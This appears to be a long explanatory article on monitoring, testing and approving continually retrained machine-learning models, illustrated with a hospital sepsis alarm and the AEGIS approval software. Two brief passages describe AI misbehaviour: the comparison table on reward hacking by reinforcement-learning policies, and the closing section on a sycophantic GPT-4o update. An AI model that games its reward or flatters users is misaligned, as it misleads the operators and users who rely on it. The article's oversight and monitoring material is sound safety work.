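An average gain can also come with a more important loss. Uy found that, with correct labels, uncertainty sampling improved balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, by 1.1 points on the telescope data. But at a false-alarm rate of 10%, the share of true signals the model detected was 9.2 points lower than for a model trained on labels for randomly chosen examples. A hospital that can tolerate only a certain rate of false alarms should compare sensitivity at that rate before adopting active learning.

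Practitioners are more positive. In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, 28 of the 33 people who described a recent project with human labellers said they would use active learning again. However, the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had published on the subject, and respondents' satisfaction does not show that active learning worked better than random selection. Uncertainty sampling was the most common method. Most teams had no independent check on when to stop; 39% stopped when the budget ran out, and 30% stopped after testing the model on a separate labelled set.

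### Online, active and reinforcement learning compared

| | Online learning | Active learning | Reinforcement learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Hours or days after bad data arrive | Usually weeks or months, at the next release | Immediate during exploration, gradual if the policy exploits its reward |
| Typical failure | The model learns from faulty or one-sided recent data | The model stays confidently wrong about cases nobody labels | The policy earns rewards in ways the operator did not intend |
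| Earliest warning sign | A sudden change in inputs or scores | Confident errors in a random audit | Reward rises while a separate measure of the goal does not |
| Point of human intervention | Before release, if the operator holds updates for a check | During labelling, and again before release | When engineers set the reward and the limits on actions |
| Route of attack | False data or feedback | Inputs built to attract selection, or false labels | Behaviour or ratings that reward bad actions |
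| Most useful control | Checks on data and on each update, with rollback | A random sample of labels, kept for testing | Firm limits on actions |

*AI Model Training*, an article by Mind Foundry, which sells active-learning technology, argues that the method reduces risk because human experts can correct a model's errors quickly. This is mostly right for bad data. A doctor would notice garbled notes, whereas a nightly update would train on them, and the hospital can keep the old infection model in service until it has tested the new one. Active learning is therefore safer than unchecked online learning when faulty data are the main danger and labels are reliable.

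The doctors' labelling can't replace a test before release, because they see 500 old records and none of the new version's scores. If software retrains the model every night on the latest labels and releases it automatically, the hospital also loses the extra time for checking, and the model changes as quickly as in online learning while keeping the blind spots of active learning.

Active learning hides errors only when the cases chosen for labelling are also the only test cases. The doctors would then see the model improve on difficult records but miss its errors on patients taking steroids. Online learning would probably correct those errors sooner if every patient's true infection status reached the training data automatically, as sepsis outcomes normally do for the alarm. The infection model doesn't get these labels automatically, so the hospital has to label a random sample of patients.

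With 100 random labels in a round, the hospital has a 47% chance of reviewing at least one of the 60 infected patients on steroids. If each round starts with a similar set of 10,000 records, the chance reaches 96% after five rounds, which take five months with monthly retraining. A random audit of 500 records would give a 95% chance in the first month. The hospital would do best to spend its first 500 labels on the audit, then begin choosing cases in the second round while still labeling 100 random records each round.

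## Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Monitoring means collecting data from a system in use to check that it still works as intended. The hospital can monitor six things about its nightly sepsis alarm. Some can be measured immediately and others only after weeks, and none reveals every fault.

| Signal | Available | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as lactate readings | Same day | New kinds of patients, broken data feeds | Concept drift, faults in the model |
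| Outputs, such as the number of alarms | Same day | Sudden changes in scores | The usual number of alarms for the wrong patients |
| Outcomes | After five days | Missed cases, whatever the cause | Short-lived faults, cases that treatment prevented |
| Results for subgroups | After weeks or months | Faults that the average hides | Groups that nobody thought to define |
| Size and direction of parameter change | At each update | Unusually large or one-sided updates | Whether the change does any harm |
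| Answers on fixed probe cases | At each update | Changes in how the model treats known cases | Errors on new kinds of patients |

### What each signal can establish

Checking inputs is quick because it uses data from every patient, not only the 10 with sepsis. Afdideh and colleagues tested their drift score on real records from two hospitals. The score flagged every batch of 500 or more patients from the second hospital and raised no false alerts on batches from the first. The sepsis alarm scores 500 patients, enough for one such batch, in two and a half days.

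But a change in inputs may be harmless. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded visits from younger users suddenly drop. If the cause is a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, they should retrain the model. If a fault in the data pipeline is corrupting the records, they need to repair it, and retraining would only teach the model the fault. Engineers can't distinguish these cases from drift statistics alone.

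Outputs are just as quick to check. The sepsis alarm normally flags about 20 of its 200 patients a day. That count would rarely exceed 33 by chance, so a count of 50 would be a clear warning. But a count of 20 is only weak evidence that the alarm is working properly.

Subgroup results can reveal a fault much sooner than the overall figure. Suppose one sepsis patient in 20 is on the cancer ward, and sensitivity there falls from 80% to 40%. Overall sensitivity falls only to 78%, and the hospital would need about 2,500 sepsis cases, or more than eight months, to detect that reliably. On the ward, it would need only about eight cases, or 16 days. But more comparisons produce more false alerts. If the hospital tested 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alert, it would have about a 64% chance of at least one.

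Engineers can measure the size of an update as the distance between the old and new parameters, √Σ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)². The total change over many updates also depends on their directions. If 100 nightly updates each have length 1, they move the model 100 from where it started if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel out. A steady direction may reflect a real change in patients, a feedback loop or slow data poisoning, so it is a reason to investigate but not proof of a fault.

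Probe cases are stored cases with known answers that staff run through every version of the model. The 1,000 sepsis patients from the validation study could serve as a set. Because the cases never change, any change in the model's answers must come from the model. If an update lowered sensitivity on these patients from 80% to 70%, the model would miss 100 more of them, and staff would know the same night. The probe cases have to stay out of the training data.

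### Separating changes in the model from changes in the world

If a locked alarm starts to flag 30 patients a day instead of 20, something about the patients or their measurements has changed. If the nightly alarm does so, the cause could also be its own updates. The hospital can separate the two by keeping a frozen copy, an earlier version whose parameters never change, and running it on the same patients without showing anyone its scores. The change in daily alarms then splits into two parts:

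**total change = (frozen copy now − original level) + (live version now − frozen copy now)**

Suppose the frozen copy now flags 26 patients a day. Then six of the 10 extra alarms come from changes in the patients or their measurements, and the other four come from updates to the model. The hospital can see this the same day, without waiting for outcomes.

Outcomes are still necessary to tell whether either change is harmful. Once the hospital has enough of them, it can compare the sensitivity of the two versions:

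| Frozen copy | Live version | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | No important change |
| 70% | 80% | Conditions changed, and the updates kept up |
| 80% | 70% | The updates made the alarm worse |
| 70% | 70% | Conditions changed and the updates did not help, or a data fault affects both versions |

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, found the second row's pattern in real surgical records. A locked risk calculator for nausea and vomiting after surgery set off their monitor during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version adapted and stayed well calibrated.

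Treatment can bias the comparison against the live version. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without treatment, and each version flags 80 of them, including five whom the other misses. Doctors see only the live version's alarms, treat those 80 patients and prevent 48 cases. Of the 52 patients who still develop sepsis, the live version flagged 32 and the frozen copy 35. Their recorded sensitivities are 62% and 67%, although the two versions are equally good. A randomised holdout would avoid this bias but is hard to justify for sepsis.

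Feng and colleagues instead monitor only patients who received ordinary care. This works if doctors' treatment decisions depend only on recorded information, or if any bias from unrecorded information stays constant. They also investigate how too much trust in a model can delay detection. If doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags, few untreated high-risk patients are left to monitor.

Their method also requires the operator to use separate data for monitoring and updating. If the hospital set aside a random half of its outcomes for monitoring, that half would include only five sepsis cases a day, and only half the data would be left for updating.

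### How long it takes to detect a decline

Suppose the alarm's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall and accepts a 5% chance of a false alert. The number of sepsis cases it needs is roughly:

**cases needed = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁))²**

With p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.7, this gives about 110 cases, which take 11 days to arrive. The last outcomes come five days later, so the hospital detects the drop on about day 16. By then the alarm has missed about 16 more patients than it would have at 80%.

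On day 16, a locked alarm would still be running the faulty version, so staff could examine it, but the nightly alarm would have changed about 16 times. The 110 cases would come from 11 versions, so staff could not tell from an alert which update caused the decline or whether the current version is still affected. To find out, they would have to run the stored versions on the probe cases.

### CUSUM step by step

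A test on a fixed number of cases is awkward for monitoring because nobody knows when a decline will start. Sequential methods update the evidence after each case instead. One of the oldest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and a simple version for the sepsis alarm works like this:

1. The score starts at zero.
2. For each sepsis patient the alarm missed, software adds 3 points.
3. For each sepsis patient the alarm flagged, it subtracts 1 point, but the score never goes below zero.
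4. When the score reaches a set threshold, staff get an alert.

The points reflect how likely each result is at 70% sensitivity compared with 80%. A miss is 1.5 times as likely at 70%, and a correct flag is 0.875 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.405 and −0.134, which are roughly in the proportion 3 to −1, so a miss scores 3 points and a correct flag scores −1. At 80% sensitivity, the points average −0.2 per case, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 70%, they average +0.2, so the score rises. Because the score cannot go below zero, months of good results cannot push it so low that it hides a later decline.

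Raising the threshold makes false alerts rarer but detection slower:

| Threshold | Average time between false alerts at 80% | Average time to detect a fall to 70%, including the five-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 55 days | 12 days |
| 30 points | 265 days | 17 days |
| 40 points | 3.1 years | 22 days |

In this range, 10 more points add about five days of delay and make false alerts four to five times as rare. *KAISEN* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in clinical risk models for 16 diseases. Doubling the CUSUM threshold cut false alerts from 59 to 11 over 48 runs. The average delay rose from 1.46 to 2.87 monitoring periods, and CUSUM detected the change in 38 runs instead of 41.

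CUSUM is poorly suited to catching a single bad nightly version. A version that flagged only five of its 10 sepsis patients would add about 10 points to the score, which would drift back down if the next version were normal. Probe cases are better at catching such a version, provided its fault affects patients like those in the probe set.

### Betting against an unchanged world

In a test martingale, another sequential method, software starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that new cases will differ from a reference set. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. An operator who raises an alert at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often anyone checks.

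The choice of reference data matters for the same reason that the frozen copy has to stay frozen. Some of these tests compare each new case with all earlier cases. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that data from after a change then gradually enter the reference set, so later cases start to look normal. Both that paper and *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) use a fixed reference set instead.

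*What Changed?* (2026) uses betting to distinguish covariate shift from concept drift. Its monitor can also report that the new data are too different from the reference to compare, so the operator knows to collect more data or choose a new reference. The scoring models train on each block of new data only after they have finished scoring it. In a small test on the paper's own benchmark, the monitor gave promising results, with no false alerts in 40 runs and no missed changes in 30.

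### Alerts only for harmful changes

Since many shifts do no harm, some researchers test directly for a rise in errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, calculate a lower limit for the model's average error since launch and an upper limit for its original error. Their test raises an alert when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever getting a false alert stays below a set level, whatever kind of shift occurs.

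Averaging over the whole period since launch can make this test slow. Suppose the sepsis alarm misses 20% of cases for 100 days and then 30%, and the tolerance is five points. The average miss rate would take another 100 days to reach 25%, even without statistical uncertainty. To detect the change sooner, the hospital would have to restart the average regularly or use CUSUM.

The original test also needs outcomes. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace outcomes with the predictions of a second model, which estimates the main model's error from a case's inputs. Their monitor tracks the share of cases with a high estimated error. In experiments with artificial shifts, it detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alerts were false. On US census data, with real differences between states and years, it detected only 48%, and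 2% of its alerts were false. The average alert came about 430 cases after the shift, which would be just over two days for the sepsis alarm.

An alert from such a monitor is worth taking seriously, but a lack of alerts is only weak evidence that nothing has drifted. The second model receives only inputs, so it can't detect pure concept drift, such as the effect of earlier antibiotics.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) adapts these tests to models that update themselves on unlabelled inputs. Such models sometimes collapse to almost zero accuracy without any outward sign. Instead of observing errors directly, the monitor estimates them from the model's uncertainty. After each update, it resets the threshold for "uncertain" by running the new version on a stored set of labelled cases. It always compares the estimated error with that of the original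 model, so a series of small declines can't lower the standard. In the paper's experiments, it reliably detected harmful declines and raised no false alerts. The monitor could still miss a model that became confidently wrong.

### How well monitoring works in practice

There is little evidence of how well most published monitoring methods work in real use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a method or tool. Of these 78, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated monitoring in live use. Detection was largely automated, but people still did much of the work of investigating and responding to alerts. For generative AI, the evidence came mostly from industry sources and vendors' claims.

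Leest and colleagues report that engineers often choose monitoring rules by individual judgement and record them only in chat messages or personal notes. Badly chosen thresholds produce so many alerts that staff stop paying attention, and whoever investigates a real alert may not know why the rule behind it exists.

Official incident reports do not fill the gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's adverse event database for 2010 to 2023. It found 943 reports in a dataset of 823 AI devices, and fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date. Two reports recorded a death, but neither reporter attributed the death to the device.

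The more basic problem is that the database collects individual failures, but a model's decline shows only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is wrong on average, but no single patient's result proves a malfunction. Similarly, if the sepsis alarm's sensitivity fell to 70%, it would miss three patients a day instead of two, and each miss would look like the ones doctors already expect. Neither covariate shift nor concept drift counts as a reportable event.

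A lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that only 5.2% of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by July 2023 had any reported adverse events. Babic and colleagues propose that makers report every three months on performance and on significant changes to training data or conditions of use. The FDA has moved in this direction. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's 2025 draft guidance says makers should have a plan for monitoring performance after sale.

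### Continuous auditing

Audits usually examine a system at one point in time, which works badly for a model that changes every night. ETSI, one of the three official European standards organisations, describes an alternative in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). Under this specification, a provider translates each legal or technical requirement into a measurable quantity with a threshold. Software then repeats the measurements on a schedule and whenever the provider deploys a new model. If a result falls outside its threshold, the system's conformity status changes. The evidence includes the parameters in use and a log of changes, so an auditor can connect each result to a version.

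One of ETSI's examples is a model that forecasts sales. Its drift measure is the population stability index, which divides the data into groups and compares each group's share now with its share in the training data:

**index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)**

The example sets a limit of 0.20 for the index. When the index reaches 0.27, after three days above the limit, the system becomes temporarily "non-conformant" and the provider gets eight days to retrain the model and adjust how it processes inputs.

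The same limit could be misleading for the sepsis alarm. If the share of cancer patients rose from 5% to 20% when the new ward opened, the index would be 0.23, and the alarm would fail the check even if it worked well for those patients. Retraining is also a risky default response to a drift alert, because the cause may be a broken data feed.

The specification helps most with measurements that are quick to repeat. Providers can run probe cases on every nightly version, but they can't get a useful new figure for live sensitivity each day because one day's outcomes have a margin of error of about 25 points. ETSI requires providers to identify the sources of uncertainty in each measurement, which should at least reveal this weakness. The EU AI Act does not require continuous auditing, but ETSI presents its method as one way to meet the Act's requirements. Providers can assess themselves, give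 an outside auditor access to the evidence, or use the evidence to obtain a certificate.

### What an alert should trigger

Staff should usually pause learning first. The alarm keeps scoring patients, but its parameters stay fixed while staff look for the cause. This prevents further damage from bad data and gives investigators a single version to examine. Staff can store new records until they have checked them. In a reinforcement-learning system, they should also stop exploration, or the software will keep trying doubtful actions without learning from them.

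In the children's hospital study, monthly retraining was almost as accurate as weekly retraining, so a needless pause of a few weeks would probably do little harm. Software can therefore pause learning automatically at a low threshold, such as 20 CUSUM points, even though this means a false alert about every 55 days. A needless pause would do more harm to an advertising system whose data go out of date within hours.

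Pausing does not repair the version in use, which may be the faulty one. The next step depends on the cause:

- If the inputs are wrong, staff repair the feed and remove the affected records before learning resumes.
- If the live version does worse than the frozen copy, the hospital can put the frozen copy into service, or roll back to a later version that still worked.
- If only the frozen copy has declined, the updates are working and learning can resume.
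- If both have declined and the data are sound, an older version won't help, and engineers need to retrain or redesign the model.
- If the fault affects only one group, such as patients on the cancer ward, the hospital can stop using the alarm for that group and let it continue elsewhere.

When no available version is good enough, people have to take over. Nurses and doctors would screen all 200 patients a day themselves, using the checks they relied on before the alarm was introduced. Because this takes staff away from other work, the hospital might require stronger evidence before switching the alarm off, such as 40 points or a clear failure on the probe cases, and leave the decision to a senior doctor. It also has to decide in advance who can switch the alarm off at night, and have staff practise screening without it.

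## Testing each update before release

Monitoring can detect a bad version only after that version has scored patients. The hospital can catch many faults earlier by treating the result of each training run as a candidate, which replaces the current version only if it passes a series of checks. Suppose the hospital now updates its sepsis alarm monthly and takes each candidate through six steps:

1. Engineers record the data, code and settings they are about to use, then train the candidate.
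2. Software tests the candidate on stored cases, against fixed limits and against the current version.
3. Software repeats the comparison for subgroups, such as patients on the cancer ward.
4. The candidate scores every patient for a week beside the live alarm, but nobody sees its scores.
5. One ward uses the candidate for two weeks.
6. The hospital extends the candidate to all wards or rolls back to the previous version.

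Some changes need the same checks even if the parameters stay fixed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes in hardware, calibration and human behaviour among those that can alter a robot's abilities and risks. A new blood analyser would be a good reason to retest the sepsis alarm.

### Tests on stored cases

The hospital still has the 1,000 sepsis cases from its validation study. It also needs stored records of patients without sepsis, because a version that flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100%. The hospital might set fixed limits of at least 78% for sensitivity and at most 8% for the false-alarm rate. A rate of 8% would mean about 15 false alarms a day instead of the usual 12.

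Running both versions on the same patients makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the candidate flags 10 sepsis patients whom the current version misses, and misses 15 whom the current version flags. Its sensitivity is 0.5 points lower. Both versions give the same result for the other 975 patients, so only the 25 disagreements add uncertainty:

**standard error of the difference ≈ √(10 + 15) / 1,000 = 0.5 points**

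Adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed difference gives a cautious estimate that the candidate is at most 1.3 points worse, so it passes if the hospital tolerates a loss of 2 points. If the hospital had tested the two versions on separate sets of 1,000 patients, the standard error would have been 1.8 points. The cautious estimate would then have been 3.5 points, and the candidate would have failed.

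Testing an update on subgroups requires more stored cases than the hospital is likely to have. Only about 50 of the 1,000 patients would come from the cancer ward, so the margin of error on sensitivity there would be 11 points. Reducing it to 5 points requires about 250 cases. The ward sees one sepsis case every two days, so the hospital would need more than a year to collect the other 200. It could instead borrow cases from other hospitals.

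A reinforcement-learning policy also needs the weighted estimates described earlier, because old records show only the results of the actions that somebody took.

### Running unseen, then on one ward

During the unseen week, the candidate scores 1,400 patients using the hospital's live data. This can reveal faults that don't show up in stored cases, such as a missing input or a slow response. If the two versions disagree about three patients a day, doctors can read all 21 charts.

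The outcomes from that week are a poor basis for comparing sensitivity because, as with the frozen copy, treatment biases the comparison against the live version. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without treatment, and the live version flags 80 of them. The candidate flags 67 of those 80 and five of the other 20. The two versions would look about equal in the records, even though the candidate's true sensitivity is 72% and the live version's is 80%. The 1,000 stored cases don't have this bias because they date from before the alarm went live.

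Using the candidate on one ward can show how staff respond to it, such as whether nurses find the new alarms confusing. But a ward that scores 40 patients a day has only about 28 sepsis cases in two weeks. The resulting estimate of sensitivity has a margin of error of 15 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss a moderate loss.

Cursor could get a precise result for its autocomplete feature much sooner. If it sent 1% of requests to a new version, that version would handle about 170,000 in an hour, enough to measure an acceptance rate of 30% to within about 0.2 percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider because requests from the same programmer are related.

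### What rollback requires

To return to an earlier version, the hospital needs more than a file of old parameters. It should store:

- the parameters and the alarm threshold that went with them
- the code that prepares the inputs, with the versions of the software it depends on
- anything else that changes during learning, such as running averages
- a list of the training records, so that engineers can find and remove bad ones
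- a log of which version scored each patient, and when

Staff who restore old parameters can easily forget to restore the threshold too. For example, the hospital might raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.35 because a new version gives generally higher scores. If staff later restore the old parameters but leave the threshold at 0.35, the old version will miss patients it used to flag. If the hospital restores the old version but resumes learning from the same corrupted records, the fault will return.

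Staff also need to know that the old version still works. It may need an input that the hospital no longer records, or perform badly on today's patients. The hospital can guard against this by keeping the previous version running in the background after each release, ready to take over. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, which would be a long time to leave a faulty sepsis alarm in use.

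### Slow decline through repeated approval

Each update can pass a comparison with the version before it while the alarm gets steadily worse. If each version is allowed to be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the last, ten updates can lower sensitivity from 80% to 60%. If the hospital instead compares every update with the original version, the minimum acceptable sensitivity stays at 78%.

Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the problem in medical AI. They considered an update acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity and made neither more than 5 points worse. They then simulated six approval rules.

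In one simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The two measures took turns, so both declined over time. A manufacturer could produce such a series without meaning to, for example by repeatedly simplifying its model or fitting it too closely to the training data. In another simulation, candidates improved for 15 rounds, then alternately declined and recovered every ten rounds. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final approved version:

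| Approval rule | Steadily worsening candidates | Improving, then fluctuating candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | Model became useless | 71.1% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limited error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |
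| The same, but proven improvements replenish the budget | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update only with the last approved version let about nine updates through, which lowered sensitivity by seven points. Comparing only with the original prevented that decline, but in the second simulation it let later versions lose most of what earlier ones had gained. The hospital should therefore compare each candidate with both the original and the best version so far. The two strictest rules compare it with every approved version.

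Strict rules also delay good updates. Feng and colleagues simulated a model that improved as its training data grew. The final version had a sensitivity of at least 95% under every rule that allowed updates, compared with 57% for the original version. But average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 92% when they approved every update and 82.5% under the two strictest rules.

The guarantees of these approval rules assume that one version's advantage over another stays about the same over time. In a simulation where the better version kept changing, the rule with a limited error budget ended at 63% sensitivity, compared with 77% for the original version. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), presents approval rules for changing populations. A hospital that retrains because its patients are changing needs such rules,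 or frequent checks that its old comparisons still hold.

### Repeated testing

Even a sound test will pass some candidates that are no better than the current version if the hospital tests enough of them. As with false alerts across 20 subgroups, if 20 such candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The simplest remedy is an error budget, which divides a total allowance for mistakes among the tests. With an annual budget of 5%, each of 12 monthly tests can have an error rate of about 0.42%. Each test then needs about twice as many cases as a single test at 5% to have the same chance of approving a real improvement. For 365 nightly tests, the rate falls to 0.014%, and each test needs more than three times as many cases as the single test.

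A fixed budget eventually runs out if updates continue indefinitely. Feng and colleagues instead tested budgets that cover a moving window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test is outside the window. Their setting allows an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals per window, which would be about one every six years for monthly updates or one every 75 days for nightly updates.

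Reusing the same test cases also makes updates look better than they are. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true sensitivity of 80% and make unrelated errors. On the 1,000 stored cases, the best of them will score about 82.4% on average, by luck. If engineers release that candidate and use its results to design the next ones, they gradually fit the model to the test set, even though they never train on it. The scores then keep rising without any improvement on new patients.

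Fresh data are the most direct remedy, and Feng and colleagues rely on newly collected data for their guarantees. The sepsis alarm gets about 300 new cases a month, but these cases occurred despite the live alarm, so they have the same bias as outcomes from the unseen week. The hospital could instead use cases from hospitals without the alarm, although their patients may differ from its own.

The hospital can also tell engineers only whether a candidate passed. This gives them much less information for fitting the next candidate to the test data than showing them which patients it missed. Machine-learning competitions have the same problem when entrants repeatedly submit models for testing on the same hidden data. One solution is to reveal a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Feng and colleagues point out that such methods can't evaluate an update that adds a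 new input, because the old test cases don't contain it.

### AEGIS

AEGIS, software that Afdideh and colleagues published in October 2026, automates much of this process. After each round of training, it decides whether to release the candidate and separately checks whether the released version is still safe. For their sepsis model, it applied these rules to the candidate in order and stopped at the first that matched:

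| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Clinical review by people | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below the first approved version's 72.3% |
| Conditional approval, with extra monitoring | Drift in 30% to 70% of the monitored inputs, or poor fairness or explainability scores |
| Approve | None of the above |

The software measures the candidate's sensitivity on a fixed set of 4,067 patients whom engineers never use for training. A separate alarm goes off if the released version's sensitivity on the newest data falls below 65% or well below that version's result on the fixed set, or if more than 90% of the monitored inputs have drifted.

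Afdideh and colleagues ran 11 iterations, numbered 0 to 10. The drift score is the share of 34 monitored inputs whose distribution has changed significantly.

| Iteration | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Patients from the same hospital | 72.3–75.3% | 0.00 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 80.9% | 0.41 | Conditional approval | No |
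| 7 | 3,000 patients from the first hospital | 70.2% | 0.00 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with badly distorted readings | 69.7% | 1.00 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | 3,000 patients from the first hospital | 82.4% | 0.03 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted readings and labels | 42.8% | 1.00 | Reject | Yes |

The extra rules changed the outcome, because the 65% floor alone would have rejected only iteration 10. AUROC stayed between 0.912 and 0.924 in every iteration, even when sensitivity fell to 42.8%, so a test based on AUROC alone would have missed the failure.

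Rejecting a candidate model does not remove its training data. In this trial, the software added every batch to the training set whether or not it accepted the model. After iteration 10, more than half of the training records were corrupted, and the next candidate would also have been trained on them unless somebody had removed them.

### Why iteration 8 passed

AEGIS sent iteration 7 to review but approved iteration 8, which had a lower sensitivity. Under the published rules, both should have gone to review because their sensitivity was more than 1.5 points below the reference of 72.3%. Iteration 7 was 2.1 points below it and iteration 8 was 2.6 points below.

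Afdideh and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the separate alarm, the reference check would have sent iteration 8 to review. They attribute the approval to the alarm "with gold-standard deferral", which the main text of their article does not define. The term presumably means that the software suspends the reference check when the alarm goes off.

A threat to the released version makes it more urgent to deploy a new one only if the new version handles the changed data better. Under the release rules, the candidate's sensitivity was measured only on the fixed test set, where it was 5.6 points lower than that of iteration 5, the last version to receive full approval. Replacing the released version could therefore have made matters worse. It would have been safer to keep the alarm and send the candidate to review.

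The difference between iterations 7 and 8 was also tiny. If sepsis was as common in the fixed test set as in the first training set, about 360 of its patients had sepsis, and the two versions differed by about two patients. When Afdideh and colleagues resampled the data, only 59% of the samples led to the same decision on iteration 7. Their software's decisions did not account for this uncertainty, although they recommend accounting for it when the test set is small.

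The drift rules also have a gap. A drift score of 0.41 led to extra monitoring of the candidate, but a score of 1.00 did not, because the rule stops at 0.70. Between 0.70 and 0.90, neither that rule nor the drift alarm applies, so drift in 80% of the inputs would not trigger either response by itself. Afdideh and colleagues left the gap deliberately, to stop the system switching back and forth between responses.

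### Brain tumours and a second hospital

The other AEGIS trial used a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. The model's Dice score measures how much its outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A candidate had to score at least 0.676 on a fixed set of 200 patients and beat the last approved version. Because doctors would use the outlines to plan surgery and radiotherapy, Afdideh and colleagues allowed only approval or rejection.

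AEGIS rejected the first two candidate updates, approved the next five as the score rose from 0.690 to 0.742, and rejected the last five. The alarm went off in rounds 3, 5 and 9, when the score on newly arrived scans fell.

The late rejections followed a change in the training data. From round 7, the researchers added scans taken before surgery, but the fixed test set contained only scans taken after treatment. The score on the fixed set eventually fell to 0.698, while the score on incoming scans rose above 0.9. Rejecting these versions was right if the model was still mainly used to outline tumours after treatment. A hospital that now mostly scanned patients before surgery might have preferred the rejected versions, but it would have needed a new test set to check whether they worked better for its patients.

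This trial also demonstrates bio-creep with a real model. If AEGIS had let each candidate score up to 0.019 below the last approved version, all five rejected candidates would have passed, because each approval would have lowered the standard for the next. The approved score would have fallen from 0.742 to 0.698. If every candidate had instead been compared with a fixed score of 0.742, only the first of the five would have passed.

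In their test of the drift score on two real hospitals, Afdideh and colleagues drew 100 batches of each size from each hospital and compared them with a reference group from the first:

| Patients in batch | AUROC for telling the hospitals apart | Average drift score, second hospital | Second-hospital batches flagged at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0% |
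| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 100% |

No batch from the first hospital reached 0.30, and none from either hospital reached the alarm level of 0.90. The difference between the hospitals was the same in every row, but the score rose with batch size because larger samples make small differences statistically significant. A fixed threshold therefore suits only one range of batch sizes. At 200 patients a day, a nightly check at 0.30 would usually miss a shift of this size.

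These two tests are better evidence than the later sepsis iterations. Afdideh and colleagues designed iterations 6 to 10 to trigger particular decisions, so the results mainly show that the software can produce each decision, as they acknowledge. All the trials used stored data, and the sepsis model used readings from each patient's whole stay in intensive care. A real alarm would have to sound before all those readings were available.

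AEGIS has no direct test for concept drift because its drift score detects only covariate shift. If concept drift made the released version perform worse, AEGIS could detect this only once it had the correct outcomes for new patients.

### Can software approve updates by itself?

Human approval of every update offers little protection when a system updates every hour. That schedule produces 8,760 candidates a year, more than anyone can examine properly, and a person who tried would probably begin to approve them out of habit.

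*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes telecommunications systems that only give advice, systems that need human approval, and systems that act automatically within an authorised scope. It argues that a system's authority should match what it can verify, as well as what it can work out. By that standard, automatic release suits an advertising model, which gets its results within the hour, much better than it suits the sepsis alarm.

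Automated testing finds only the faults that its tests measure. An automatic system based on OpenAI's standard evaluations would have released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Human review did not stop it either, because OpenAI went ahead despite some testers' doubts. A human check is useful only if the reviewer has time to investigate and the authority to stop a release.

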